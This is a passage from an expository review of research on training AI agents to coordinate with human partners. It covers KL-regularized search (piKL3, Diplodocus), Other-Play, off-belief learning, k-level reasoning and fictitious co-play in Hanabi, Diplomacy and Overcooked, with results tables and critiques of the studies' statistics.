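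The first sum is the expected value. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the "KL" in the name, which is zero when π equals the anchor and grows as the two move apart. The solution is

P(a) ∝ π_anchor(a) · exp( Q(a) / λ )

A large λ keeps the program close to human play, and a small λ lets it follow its own estimates. Take two moves, one that people usually choose and one that is worth more:

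| | Usual move | Better move |
|---|---|---|
| **Anchor probability** | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **Estimated value** | 1 | 2 |
| **Final probability, λ = 1** | 77% | 23% |
| **Final probability, λ = 0.2** | 6% | 94% |

With λ = 1, the products are 0.9 × e¹ ≈ 2.45 and 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74, and dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 77 and 23 per cent. The two moves are equally likely when λ is about 0.46.

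When both moves have the same value, as keeping left and keeping right do, the probabilities stay at 90 and 10 per cent whatever λ is, so the program follows human habit. This is the important case for coordination. Where people tend to make a serious mistake, the values differ and the program can correct it. The rule never selects a move that has zero probability under the anchor, however high its estimated value. The result also depends on Q, which in a cooperative game depends on what the program assumes its partner will do next.

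Staying close to people and playing well conflicted less than one might expect. Jacob and colleagues combined the strongest version of Maia with Monte Carlo tree search, the look-ahead method in programs such as AlphaZero, which makes a similar trade-off. With a well-chosen setting, the search raised the share of human moves predicted correctly from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent. When they let the program depart too far from the clone, its accuracy fell to 52.4 per cent. Across chess and Go, programs with some settings beat the plain clone in more than 90 per cent of games while still predicting people better. This fits the idea that people look ahead, unlike a clone. The researchers did not test how well these programs play against people.

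### The three steps of piKL3 in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues applied the rule three times to produce piKL3, a Hanabi partner. They first trained an ordinary clone on about 240,000 unfiltered two-player games from the website BoardGameArena.

The researchers first made a better model of human players. They had two copies of the clone play together, each searching before it moved and combining its estimates with the clone's habits according to the rule above. Because players cannot see their own cards, each search began by sampling possible hands from a separate network trained to predict them. The researchers drew λ for each player from ranges centred on 1, 2, 5 and 10, so that the games covered several levels of skill. Producing 250,000 games took 500 graphics processors 42 hours. They then trained a new model on these games, with the level of λ as an additional input. Paired with itself, the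 new model averaged from 21.81 points at the weakest setting to 22.66 at the strongest, compared with 19.72 for the original clone.

Next they trained a best response to this model, but kept it near human play. When the agent chooses an action, it maximises

Q(a) + λ log π_clone(a)

with λ at 0.1. If people choose one move 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, the rarer move has to be worth at least 0.1 × log 9 ≈ 0.22 more before the agent prefers it. This mostly settles choices between moves of similar value, which is where an unrestricted agent could drift into habits that only a clone would tolerate.

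Finally, piKL3 searches during the game. Its anchor is now the best response from the previous step, and it assumes that its partner will behave like the improved human model. A high λ of 2 keeps it close to the anchor unless the search finds a large difference in value. The search is meant to prevent disasters in situations the agent never met in training, where a network may try to play an unplayable card. Simulating a few turns is enough to show that this would lose a life.

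### Two experiments with Hanabi players

Hu and colleagues tested piKL3 with people twice. In the first experiment, 56 testers, recruited from forums, social media and Hanabi groups, each played one game with piKL3, one with a plain best response to the original clone and one with a human expert who had played for more than 500 hours. The order of the games and the user names were random, and both agents waited before moving so that testers could not identify them by their timing. A team that lost all three lives scored 0. The table gives average scores with standard errors.

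| Testers' own rating of their level | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer (2) | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| Beginner (17) | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| Expert (14) | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |
| **All (56)** | **14.54 ± 1.47** | **16.73 ± 1.27** | **17.18 ± 1.28** |

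The paper concludes that piKL3 outperforms human experts in this setting. Its lead is 2.64 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 1.95 if the two averages are treated as independent, so chance could easily explain it. Every tester played with both kinds of partner, so a comparison within testers might have been more precise, but Hu and colleagues do not report one. The two agents performed almost equally well.

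Human experts scored 23.14 with one another but only 9.12 with beginners. They have the same difficulty as agents trained by self-play, because their refined system of hints works best with partners who know it. The agents trained on human data had learned from a website with players of all levels, and they did relatively well with ordinary players but less well with experts.

For the second experiment, the researchers recruited only experts and let each play up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents. The experts knew which agent they had and earned 60 cents a point. They averaged 22.23 ± 0.52 points over 113 games with piKL3 and 21.21 ± 0.59 over 111 games with the plain best response. They reached the maximum score in 31.9 per cent of games with piKL3 and 22.5 per cent with the plain best response.

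Hu and colleagues report p = .097 for the difference in points and p = .058 for the difference in perfect games, and call both "strongly suggestive". These values match the averages and standard errors only if the tests were one-sided, which means they counted only evidence in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would give about .19 and .11. The evidence is weaker still because the games came from a limited number of people, each of whom may have played well or badly throughout.

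The budget did not allow a study with real people that separated the effects of the three steps. The comparison agent had also learned from all 240,000 games. The experiments therefore suggest that a best response to a clone can be a decent partner when the clone has plenty of data, and that the additional parts of piKL3 may add about a point with experts. They cannot show how much the human data contributed, because every agent tested had learned from them.

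### Diplomacy: alliances among rivals

The board game Diplomacy provides that missing comparison, although it is not a common-payoff game. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and whoever controls 18 wins. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the order matches the attack exactly. Players thus need allies among their rivals to make progress. In the "no-press" version they cannot exchange messages, so they can only signal through their moves. If nobody wins outright, each player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of all players' squared counts. With seven equally good players, the average score is 1/7, or 14.3 per cent.

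Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play without any human data. In a two-player version, where alliances are impossible, it won 87 per cent of the points in 26 games against top human players. In the seven-player game, one DORA playing against six copies of SearchBot, a program that had learned from human games, averaged 11 per cent. One SearchBot among six DORAs averaged 1.1 per cent. Each group had settled on a way of playing that the outsider could not join. Two separately trained DORAs were also incompatible. One copy among six of the other averaged 7.5 or 3.2 per cent, depending on which was outnumbered.

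*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then tested DORA and a new agent, Diplodocus, with people instead of programs. Diplodocus applies the piKL rule during both self-play and the game itself, always anchored to the same clone of human players. Its search models opponents as varying in how closely they follow the clone, with λ values from 0.0001 to 0.1, a range that covers both strong and clumsy players. It normally chooses its own move with a λ of 0.0001, so it predicts human-like play from others but mostly follows its own estimates.

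A tournament of 200 games brought together 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. Each of the four agents played 50 games:

| Agent | Use of human data | Average score ± standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Anchor in training and play | 27% ± 4% |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with more freedom in training | 26% ± 4% |
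| BRBot | Best response to a clone | 23% ± 4% |
| DORA | None | 13% ± 3% |

Diplodocus scored about twice as much as DORA, a gap of nearly three standard errors. Bakhtin and colleagues concede that its advantage over BRBot is too small to establish with 50 games each, and that the tournament does not prove Diplodocus better than the best human players. They could run many more games against a mixed group of programs, and in those both versions of Diplodocus scored 28 to 29 per cent and BRBot scored 18. Three expert players judged the tournament games without knowing which agent was which. Each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

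The games between programs also offer evidence about when to use human data. One agent started with networks trained on human games and then learned through self-play with no anchor. It scored 15 per cent, hardly more than DORA's 13, and its moves became less human-like during training. Self-play can evidently gradually undo the effect of starting from human data in a game as large as Diplomacy, even if a good starting point is enough in the corridor.

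Full Diplomacy allows players to negotiate in private messages. Meta's Cicero combined a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, extensive human data and a planner. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) describes 24 games in which people filled 69 of the 168 seats and copies of Cicero filled the other 99. Cicero won 20 games, but it would have won about 14 if every seat had had an equal chance. It also ended with more supply centres on average than people who played the same countries, which supports the view that its strategy was stronger.

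People could often tell which player was Cicero, and those who had met it before were better at this. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) summarises the study as showing that Cicero succeeded mainly through superior strategy, not communication. Winning at Diplomacy therefore does not show that a program is a good teammate. It may need to predict people well enough to make an alliance work for a few turns, and then win by outplaying them.

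### The cost in human data

Hanabi is popular online, so records of 240,000 games exist. A household robot would have no comparable dataset, and Hu and colleagues say piKL3's main limitation is that it needs so much data. Other methods need far less human data because they get the rest of their knowledge from another source. In the traffic game, the agent learned to drive through self-play, so it needed only 20 observations to learn which side of the road to use.

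Kantack (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*, built a Hanabi agent from 376 of his own decisions. He made up for the small dataset with hand-made knowledge. The agent scores each move on 12 factors he drew up with help from intermediate players, such as whether a hint singles out a playable card, so training only had to find a weight for each factor. Kantack first chose weights that reproduced his own decisions, which gave a simple clone, and then searched for weights that scored well with the clone as a partner. The second set put more than six times as much weight as the first on getting the partner to play a playable card. It also made the agent discard more readily, probably because the agent judged discards better than the clone did.

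The agent won an internal challenge at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, in which 21 people played with seven agents. It averaged 16.5 points, about four more than an agent trained by off-belief learning, a method that uses no human data. Kantack suggests that the winning agent may be a better teammate than another person, but that comparison is based on games with only two people.

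| Method | Human data used | People who tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Augmented self-play in traffic (Lerer and Peysakhovich) | 20 observed actions | None |
| Weighted factors in Hanabi (Kantack) | 376 decisions | 21 |
| Clone as partner in Overcooked (Carroll and colleagues) | About 16 games per kitchen | 60 |
| piKL3 in Hanabi (Hu and colleagues) | About 240,000 games | 56, then a group of experts |

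Newer Diplomacy programs use language models that have already learned from a great deal of human writing, so they still depend on human data, but not on records of the game. *Democratizing Diplomacy* mentions DipLLM, which needs only minimal additional training. The paper's own software lets any general language model play.

Small datasets remain a problem for agents that start without prior knowledge. In 2025, Dizdarević and colleagues gave several methods a limited set of Hanabi games, and all of them scored lower with human proxies than off-belief learning, which used no human data. Kantack's result with real people suggests that small datasets can help, but the two studies used different partners and agents. The proxies imitate players who use one system of hints, and Kantack's agents began with 12 factors that already described how people think about the game. A few hundred decisions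 can set 12 weights, but a large network has to learn the purpose of hints from the same records.

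## Avoiding arbitrary conventions without human data

Arbitrary codes can confuse a partner who doesn't know them. One way to prepare an agent for strangers without data on how they play is to design training that produces the same sensible policy whatever the random seed. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) sets out the standard version of the problem, in which developers agree on a learning rule, then train their agents separately without data on anyone's behaviour. Whether such a method also helps people depends on whether a person new to the game will reason about it in much the same way.

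### The lever game

Hu and colleagues used a small puzzle to introduce a method called Other-Play. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking. If they choose the same lever, they get its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers have a reward of 1.0 and one has a reward of 0.9.

The nine levers are indistinguishable, so the strangers have no way to agree on one of them. If both pick among the nine at random, they match one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average. If both choose the lever that pays 0.9, they earn 0.9 every time, because there is only one such lever.

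Self-play does not find this answer, because two agents that train together can settle on any of the nine other levers and earn 1.0. Across 30 runs, self-play agents did this and then could not coordinate with agents from other runs. Other-Play agents chose the 0.9 lever and earned 0.9 with partners from their own run and from other runs.

### Practising with a relabelled partner

A symmetry of a game is a way of renaming its situations and actions that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping two of the nine equal levers is a symmetry. Swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not, because it changes what a choice pays. Write φ for a symmetry and φ(π) for the policy π with its labels changed accordingly. Other-Play looks for the policy that maximises

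E_φ[ S(π, φ(π)) ]

where E_φ is the average over all the symmetries, each equally likely. Without φ, this is ordinary self-play.

In the lever game, let x be the probability that the policy chooses the 0.9 lever. Both players choose it with probability x². Both choose among the other nine with probability (1 − x)², and after the random renaming their choices match one time in nine. The average score is therefore

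0.9x² + (1 − x)² / 9

which is 0.11 when x is 0 and reaches its maximum of 0.9 when x is 1. A fixed favourite among the nine no longer earns anything extra, because the renaming turns the partner's favourite into a random one.

To apply this in Hanabi, Hu and colleagues shuffled the names of the five colours separately for each player in every training game. One player's red hint might reach the other as blue. A code such as "red means discard your first card" fails during training, so the agents do not learn it. The ranks keep their names because they are not interchangeable.

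The designer has to know the game's symmetries, because the average is taken over a list that the designer supplies. If the list leaves out a symmetry, agents can still base an arbitrary convention on it. If the list includes a false one, such as swapping 1s and 5s, training penalises distinctions that the agents need. The list is easy to write for a card game with interchangeable colours, but *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) points out that finding the symmetries of an arbitrary game is computationally hard.

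Other-Play also needs a game in which some choice stands out. In the corridor, the only options are keeping left and keeping right, and swapping them changes nothing, so every policy averages exactly 0.5 under the Other-Play formula. A person would use the local rule of the road, but this approach excludes such information about people.

### Codes that survive the shuffling

In two-player Hanabi, Other-Play raised the cross-play average of SAD agents from 2.52 points to 15.32 without noticeably lowering their self-play scores. An extra training task, in which the network also predicts whether each of its own cards is playable, discardable or unknown, raised the cross-play score even more, to 17.65. With both, the agents averaged 22.07. The improvement also depended on the network: the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly under Other-Play, while more complicated ones settled on different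 strategies. (In a newer test with a game called Yokai, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, found no meaningful loss when they paired Other-Play agents from 11 implementations.)

Some arbitrary conventions treat all colours alike, so shuffling the colours cannot remove them. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". More often, the agents learned to name a card's rank to mark it as playable. Naming its colour would work just as well, but shuffling the colours cannot turn one convention into the other. In a later experiment, Other-Play agents averaged 22.81 points with a partner that marked playable cards by rank and 4.05 with one that marked them by colour.

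### Twenty people and two Hanabi agents

The 20 board-game club members who tested Other-Play knew Hanabi but were not experts, and they were told nothing about how the agents played. The researchers chose the Other-Play agent with the best cross-play score, one that had also learned to predict its own cards. The control was a leading self-play agent from an earlier project.

| | Other-Play agent | Self-play control |
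|---|---|---|
| **Average score ± standard error** | 15.75 ± 1.23 | 9.15 ± 1.18 |
| **Games that ended with all lives lost** | 45% | 85% |
| **Decks on which it scored higher (2 ties)** | 15 | 3 |

A one-sided test on the decks gives p = .004, so the Other-Play agent's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less clear how much of the lead comes from shuffling the colours. Hu and colleagues downloaded the control instead of training it alongside the Other-Play agent, so the two differed in other ways too. They also tested only one agent of each kind. The averages include points from teams that lost all their lives, which happened in almost half of the games with the Other-Play agent. The researchers report that an older agent with hand-written rules had averaged about 15 points with people.

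The control had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, but it did not score as well with people.

### Reading past actions as if they were random

Other-Play removes only the codes that break a listed symmetry. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) targets the inference that gives any code its meaning. Grounded information follows from the rules alone. For example, if a partner points out that a card is green, it is green. Inferring that the card is also playable requires an assumption about when the partner gives such hints.

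Off-belief learning fixes that assumption before training starts. The designer picks a base policy, π₀, and the agent interprets every past action as if π₀ had chosen it. For each hand x that fits what the agent has seen, its belief is

P(x | history) ∝ P(x) · Π π₀(a | x)

where the product runs over the partner's past actions a. If π₀ acts at random, π₀(a | x) is practically the same for every possible hand, so it cancels. A green hint rules out hands in which that card is not green, and tells the agent nothing more.

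The agent then trains in imagined games. At its turn, it draws a possible hand from this belief and tries an action. The current version of the new policy, π₁, plays the partner's reply, and the algorithm records the reward and the estimated value of the position at the agent's next turn. Over many trials, the agent learns the value of each action. It therefore treats past moves as random but expects competent play from now on. It learns to give useful hints because a partner who also follows π₁ will act on the hints' literal content.

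In a turn-based game of limited length, a given π₀ leads to only one π₁. (The proof gives better actions a higher probability instead of always choosing the best, which also settles ties.) On the last turn, the value of each action depends only on the belief, which π₀ fixes. Action values on the turn before depend only on that belief and on how the last turn is played, and so on back to the start. Separate training runs should therefore produce the same policy, and the designer does not have to list any symmetries. The guarantee fails when players move at the same time. In the corridor, there are no past actions to reinterpret, so off-belief learning is the same as self-play and can settle on either side.

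Hu and colleagues illustrate the method with an earlier version of the cat-and-dog game that Gessler and colleagues later used. Alice sees the animal and can signal with a light bulb without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal too, or end the game and gain 1 point. Bob's guess again wins or loses 10 points, but he can also stop and gain half a point. Self-play agents use the bulb. With partners from other runs, they score 10 about half the time and −10 the rest, depending on whether both agents use "on" for the same animal. Off-belief agents remove the barrier and score 5 with every partner.

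### Adding conventions level by level

An agent that takes hints only at face value misses information, so designers can repeat the method with the trained policy as the new base. The level 1 agent treats past moves as random. The level 2 agent assumes they came from a level 1 agent, which gives helpful hints and avoids bad moves. If a partner passes up an apparently good move, the level 2 agent infers that the partner knows a reason against it. Level 3 uses level 2 as its base, and so on.

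Conventions emerge from this process without anyone choosing them. A level 1 agent hints a card's colour or its rank first, depending on which is more likely to leave the partner with a card known to be playable. A level 2 agent can then infer what the card probably is from the order of the hints. Separate runs tend to produce the same habits at level 1 because the order serves a purpose.

The table gives average Hanabi scores. The clone is a human proxy that Hu and colleagues trained on about 241,000 two-player and 114,000 three-player games from BoardGameArena.

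| Agent | Two players: self-play | Cross-play | With clone | Three players: self-play | Cross-play | With clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 | 23.98 | 17.36 | 12.18 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 | 20.52 | 20.41 | 13.10 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 | 22.71 | 22.50 | 14.09 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 | 23.19 | 22.85 | 13.96 |
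| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 | 23.38 | 23.02 | 13.88 |

Level 1 uses hardly any conventions, yet it scores almost 21 points in two-player games, which is surprisingly high for a game that relies on hidden meanings. For more than 60 per cent of the cards it plays, the information it has is enough to determine the colour and rank.

In three-player cross-play, where each agent comes from a different run, Other-Play scores more than six points lower than in self-play, while the level 4 agents lose less than half a point. When paired with the clone, the off-belief agents outscore Other-Play by one to two points in three-player games and by five to eight in two-player games. Adding levels stops helping early. In three-player games, the clone scores highest with level 2 agents, though the differences between the upper levels are within the margin of error.

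The paper presents these figures as progress in human–AI coordination, but no people took part. People have since played with off-belief agents, with mixed results. They scored lower with an off-belief agent than with Kantack's Hanabi agent, but *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), a study with 241 people, reports that off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings for teamwork.

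### A similar ladder: k-level reasoning

Behavioural game theorists have long described human players with a ladder of this kind, called k-level reasoning. A level 0 player acts at random, and each higher level gives the best response to the one below. K-level reasoning differs from off-belief learning in what it assumes about the partner's future actions. A level 1 player in k-level reasoning expects the partner to go on acting at random, so giving hints is pointless. In the cat-and-dog game, this player ends the game for 1 point. In two-player Hanabi, it averages about 4 points with a copy of itself, compared with almost 21 for level 1 of off-belief learning.

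Hu and colleagues tried k-level training while working on Other-Play, but abandoned it after cross-play scores of about 2. Cui and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on the training schedule. When they trained five levels one after another, for 24 hours each, the level 5 agent averaged 22.77 points with the level 4 agent it had trained with, but 17.04 with level 4 agents from other runs. It lost all its lives in about 20 per cent of games with unfamiliar partners, compared with 0.4 per cent with its training partner. The level 5 agent had adapted to one fixed policy, including that policy's quirks.

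Training all five levels at once, for 24 hours in total, almost closed that gap, with scores of 23.47 and 23.16. Every level starts out nearly random and keeps changing, so the level above trains with many versions of its partner, which is close to training with a varied set of partners. Hints from a changing partner also carry less hidden meaning, which pushes the agent towards their literal content.

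Cui and colleagues then trained one more agent as a best response to all the levels, mostly the top two. It averaged 23.29 points in cross-play and 16.59 with a clone of human play. Level 4 of off-belief learning scored 16.00 with the clone in their paper and 16.76 in the off-belief paper, so the two methods perform about equally on this measure. The choice between them may depend on practical needs, because k-level training requires neither a list of symmetries nor a simulator that can continue a game from an imagined hand.

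### Hints that resemble what they refer to

A customer who shares no language with a shopkeeper can wave a red hat to ask for strawberries instead of blueberries. Most people would understand, though there is no rule that red things stand for red fruit. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features*, noticed that agents rarely use such resemblances, and suspected that the design of their networks was the cause. An ordinary network has one output for each action, and its input doesn't include the information that the action "show the 2B" involves a 2 and a B.

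The idea was tested in a two-player game in which each player holds five cards, all visible to both. Each card has a number from 1 to 3 and a letter from A to C. One player, the hinter, knows which of the other's cards is the target and shows one of their own cards as a clue. The guesser then picks a card. If the hinter holds a copy of the target, the clue is obvious, but some cases need more thought. Suppose in a smaller game the hinter holds 1B and 3C, and the guesser holds 1B and 2A. If the hinter shows 3C, the target must be 2A, because the hinter would have shown their own 1B if the target were 1B.

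The new network takes the cards and the features of a possible action as input, compares them through a mechanism called attention, and estimates the action's value. Each design was trained in 20 runs of ordinary self-play. Other networks won 76 to 87 per cent of games in self-play and 26 to 30 per cent in cross-play, where random guessing wins 28 per cent. The new network's runs fell into two groups. In one, agents matched similar cards and won 77 per cent of games with one another. In the other, they matched dissimilar cards and won 71 per cent. Agents paired across the two groups almost always failed.

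Ten students each gave hints in 15 random games, without feedback and believing that the guesser would be a person. Other students guessed correctly in 75 per cent of the games. Agents from the group that matched similar cards guessed correctly in 77 per cent, and chose the same card as the human guesser in 81 per cent. An ordinary network did little better than chance.

This is striking because the agents had never seen any human data, but the test involved only ten students, and the agents only had to understand hints, not give them. More important, the researchers tested only the group that matched similar cards. The network design had reduced a huge number of possible codes to two, as in the corridor, and a human then chose between them.

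Neither Other-Play nor off-belief learning did well in this game. Other-Play won 35 per cent of cross-play games, and off-belief learning did no better than chance. Showing a card carries no penalty and reveals nothing about the target by itself. It works as a hint only because people expect it to be one, so an agent that treats past actions as random can't use it to infer the target.

### The points left on the table

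People use conventions, so an agent that uses none scores fewer points than it could. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) measured how far human play departs from the literal content of hints. For every card played in 425 Hanabi games from hanab.live, they calculated the chance that it would fail, given only the hints and the visible cards. For example, if eight unseen copies fit a card's hints and three are playable, the play has a literal failure probability of 5/8. They then subtracted the share of plays that actually failed.

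When pairs of people played Hanabi, their plays failed 26.2 percentage points less often than the literal content of the hints predicted. The cards they played failed 5.3 per cent of the time. If they had always played the card that was safest according to the hints' literal content, 15.6 per cent would have failed on the same turns. These players probably rely on conventions more than most, because players on the site use the H-group system of conventions.

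People also do worse when their partner's hints have no intention behind them. In older games between people and agents with hand-written rules, the cards that people played looked about equally risky with every agent when judged only by literal information. But 34.4 per cent of these plays failed with an agent that did not reason about intent, compared with 14.4 per cent with the best of the agents that chose hints to prompt a particular action from the person.

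The aim is to avoid only arbitrary conventions, and off-belief learning still allows the others. Fukushima and colleagues applied the same measure to five levels of off-belief agents and found that the gap rose from 1.6 points at the first level to 21.7 at the fifth. The higher-level agents played cards that looked riskier but failed about 2 per cent of the time instead of 6. An agent that has never seen a person play may therefore be able to learn much of what a human pair reads into a hint. However, the gap shows only that a partner's choices carried extra information, not that the agent would interpret a human's choices correctly.

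The scores with clones suggest that it often would not. Two copies of the two-player clone average 21.01 points together, but a level 4 agent and the clone average only 16.76. Some human conventions presumably do not follow from the rules of the game, so an agent can learn them only from data or from its partner. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people often adapt to each other and create conventions during a game, which off-belief learning cannot do.

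## Training with a varied set of partners

People make up conventions as they play, and an agent trained with only one kind of partner has no incentive to learn to notice them. If its training partners behave differently, the agent scores higher by paying attention to which one it has. Since 2021, several research groups have proposed ways to produce varied partners, mostly without human data.

### Fictitious co-play

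Strouse and colleagues developed fictitious co-play, the simplest of these methods. In the first of its two stages, 32 agents learn Overcooked by self-play in separate runs that differ only in the random seed. The researchers keep three versions, or checkpoints, of each agent to represent players of low, middle and high skill: the untrained network, the version that scored closest to half the final reward, and the finished agent.

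In the second stage, the researchers freeze all 96 versions, so their policies no longer change. A new agent then trains with them, meeting one at random in each game. If ρ(i, k) is version k of partner i, training increases

(1/96) · Σᵢ Σₖ S(π, ρ(i, k))

so the new agent learns a best response to the whole population.

In the corridor, about half the finished partners would keep left and half would keep right, so an agent that always keeps left averages 0.5 with them. An agent that waits to see which side its partner takes, and then keeps to the same side, can score 1. The agent has to adjust because a frozen partner never gives way. In Overcooked, the agent's network has a memory, so it can also use what its partner did earlier in the game.

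Strouse and colleagues compared fictitious co-play with population play, which trains 32 agents with one another. Those agents score more if they all play the same way, so their variety shrinks. In fictitious co-play, the partners train separately, so they have no incentive to adopt a shared convention. This takes a lot of computing time, because each partner trains for a billion game steps, or 32 billion in total, before the final agent starts training. Saving earlier versions of the partners requires no extra training.

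### What the weaker partners contribute

To find out which kind of variety matters, Strouse and colleagues removed the untrained and half-trained versions, leaving 32 fully trained partners. They also tried varying the partners' network design. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per 540-step game across the five kitchens.

| Test partner | Fictitious co-play | Without earlier versions | With varied networks | With varied networks, without earlier versions |
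|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| New self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| New untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

An agent trained only with experts delivers almost nothing with a partner that moves at random. The last row favours the full method, because a third of its training partners were untrained agents of the same kind. The fall from 10.6 to 4.7 with the human proxy is better evidence, because no agent in this table trained with a model of people.

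The 32 finished partners already had different conventions, so that variety alone was not enough. This fits Gessler and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar situations cause much of the trouble between Overcooked agents. It also bears on whether the clone used by Carroll and colleagues helped only by adding noise. Partners that don't play like any real person can evidently provide much of the benefit, at least when the agent is tested with a proxy. But the researchers removed the untrained and half-trained versions together, so it is unclear whether medium skill matters or whether random movement would be enough.

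Adding more training partners of the same kind helps only up to a point. In Strouse and colleagues' tests with the proxy, deliveries rose from 8.4 with four training partners to 10.6 with 32, but only to 10.8 with 128.

### The study with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues recruited participants in the United States through Prolific, a website for online studies. After a tutorial and a practice game, each person played 20 one-minute games, four in each kitchen. After every two games, they rated which of the two partners they preferred on a five-point scale. They earned a bonus of 10 cents per soup, which averaged $6.74 per person, so they probably delivered between three and four soups a game.

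People delivered more soups with the fictitious co-play agent than with any other agent. In the table, t is the difference in deliveries divided by its standard error, so a larger value means stronger evidence of a difference.

| Fictitious co-play compared with | Deliveries | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | t = 12.3, p < .001 | p < .001 |
| Population play | t = 8.2, p < .001 | p = .011 |
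| Agent trained with a human clone | t = 7.8, p < .001 | p = .047 |
| Fictitious co-play without earlier versions | t = 14.4, p < .001 | p = .003 |

The analysis accounted for each person playing many games, so these figures are more trustworthy than those of Carroll and colleagues. The advantage in deliveries is clear. The paper also reports that participants had a "strong subjective preference" for its agent over all the others, but the evidence that they preferred it to the clone-trained agent only just reaches the usual significance threshold of .05. In the Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination layouts, participants sometimes preferred a different agent.

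People delivered about as many soups with the clone-trained agent as with the population-play agent, but they preferred the clone-trained agent (p = .003).

Recordings of the games suggest why fictitious co-play did well. People stood still most of the time, which fully trained self-play agents seldom do, so an agent that has trained only with such partners is unprepared for a person who pauses. The fictitious co-play agent moved more than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, probably because it got stuck behind people less often. It also used both pots about equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

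### Does this make human data unnecessary?

The experiment in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* supports a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests, because the agent that did use human data had very little of it. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games between people per kitchen, each 1,200 steps long, and used half of this data to build the clone that the agent trained with. At the speed of their study, that half is about ten minutes of play per kitchen. Carroll and colleagues had about three times as many games.

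Strouse and colleagues saw no noticeable difference in performance between the two projects' clones, which weakens this objection. But clones with similar scores can differ in how much human behaviour they cover. The comparison was also between training with one clone and training with 96 partners, so it tested variety as well as human data. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the two, and cite earlier work in which an agent trained with several clones cooperated more robustly with unfamiliar agents.

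A later study with people reversed the result. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) recruited 80 people to play one-minute games with nine types of agent, in random order. The games took place in Counter Circuit and a harder version, Multi-strategy Counter, where players can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. The clone-trained agent averaged 53.5 points in Counter Circuit and 85.3 in Multi-strategy Counter, while fictitious co-play averaged 26.2 and 34.4.

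Liang and colleagues used a smaller version of fictitious co-play, with eight seeds instead of 32, and trained the final agent for a tenth as many steps. The smaller population probably explains only part of the gap, since going from 32 partners to eight in the tests by Strouse and colleagues reduced deliveries with the proxy from 10.6 to 9.1. The shorter training may have mattered more, and a kitchen with two recipes may require more partners. Together, the studies show that an agent trained without human data can beat one trained with a poor clone, but not that human data is useless once the partners are varied.

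### Half-trained agents are not beginners

The main objection to fictitious co-play is that its partly trained checkpoints may not represent less skilled people well. *On the Pitfalls of Learning to Cooperate with Self Play Agents* (Biswas, Guan and Kambhampati, 2024) compared such checkpoints with people in Overcooked and found that self-play agents learn in a different pattern from people, and that a partly trained agent behaves very differently from a less skilled person.

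Two partners that each earn half the final reward can play differently, because the reward measures only how much they score. One might do every part of the job slowly, so the agent should share all the tasks with it. Another might fill pots at full speed but never deliver a soup, so the agent should take over the deliveries. A half-trained network may never have learned that soup needs a dish, whereas a person who has just read the instructions knows this even if they are slow to find the right key.

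Despite this objection, removing the checkpoints clearly made the agent worse in the human study. Training partners that don't resemble people can still be useful, as long as they force the agent to cope with delays and odd positions. But an agent trained this way may be unprepared for the errors people make, and it spends much of its training with partners unlike any person.

Some researchers have changed which checkpoints they use. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) assumes that people have at least basic skill, and collects data from checkpoints that achieve 35, 70 and 100 per cent of the best checkpoint's reward. Others still use checkpoints to vary partners' skill, but look for a better way to vary their style.

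### Rewarding partners for being different

Maximum entropy population-based training, or MEP, gives the partners a bonus for variety while they learn. At each step, it averages the action probabilities of all the partners in the population. Call this average ρ̄. The partners then receive

r + α · H(ρ̄)

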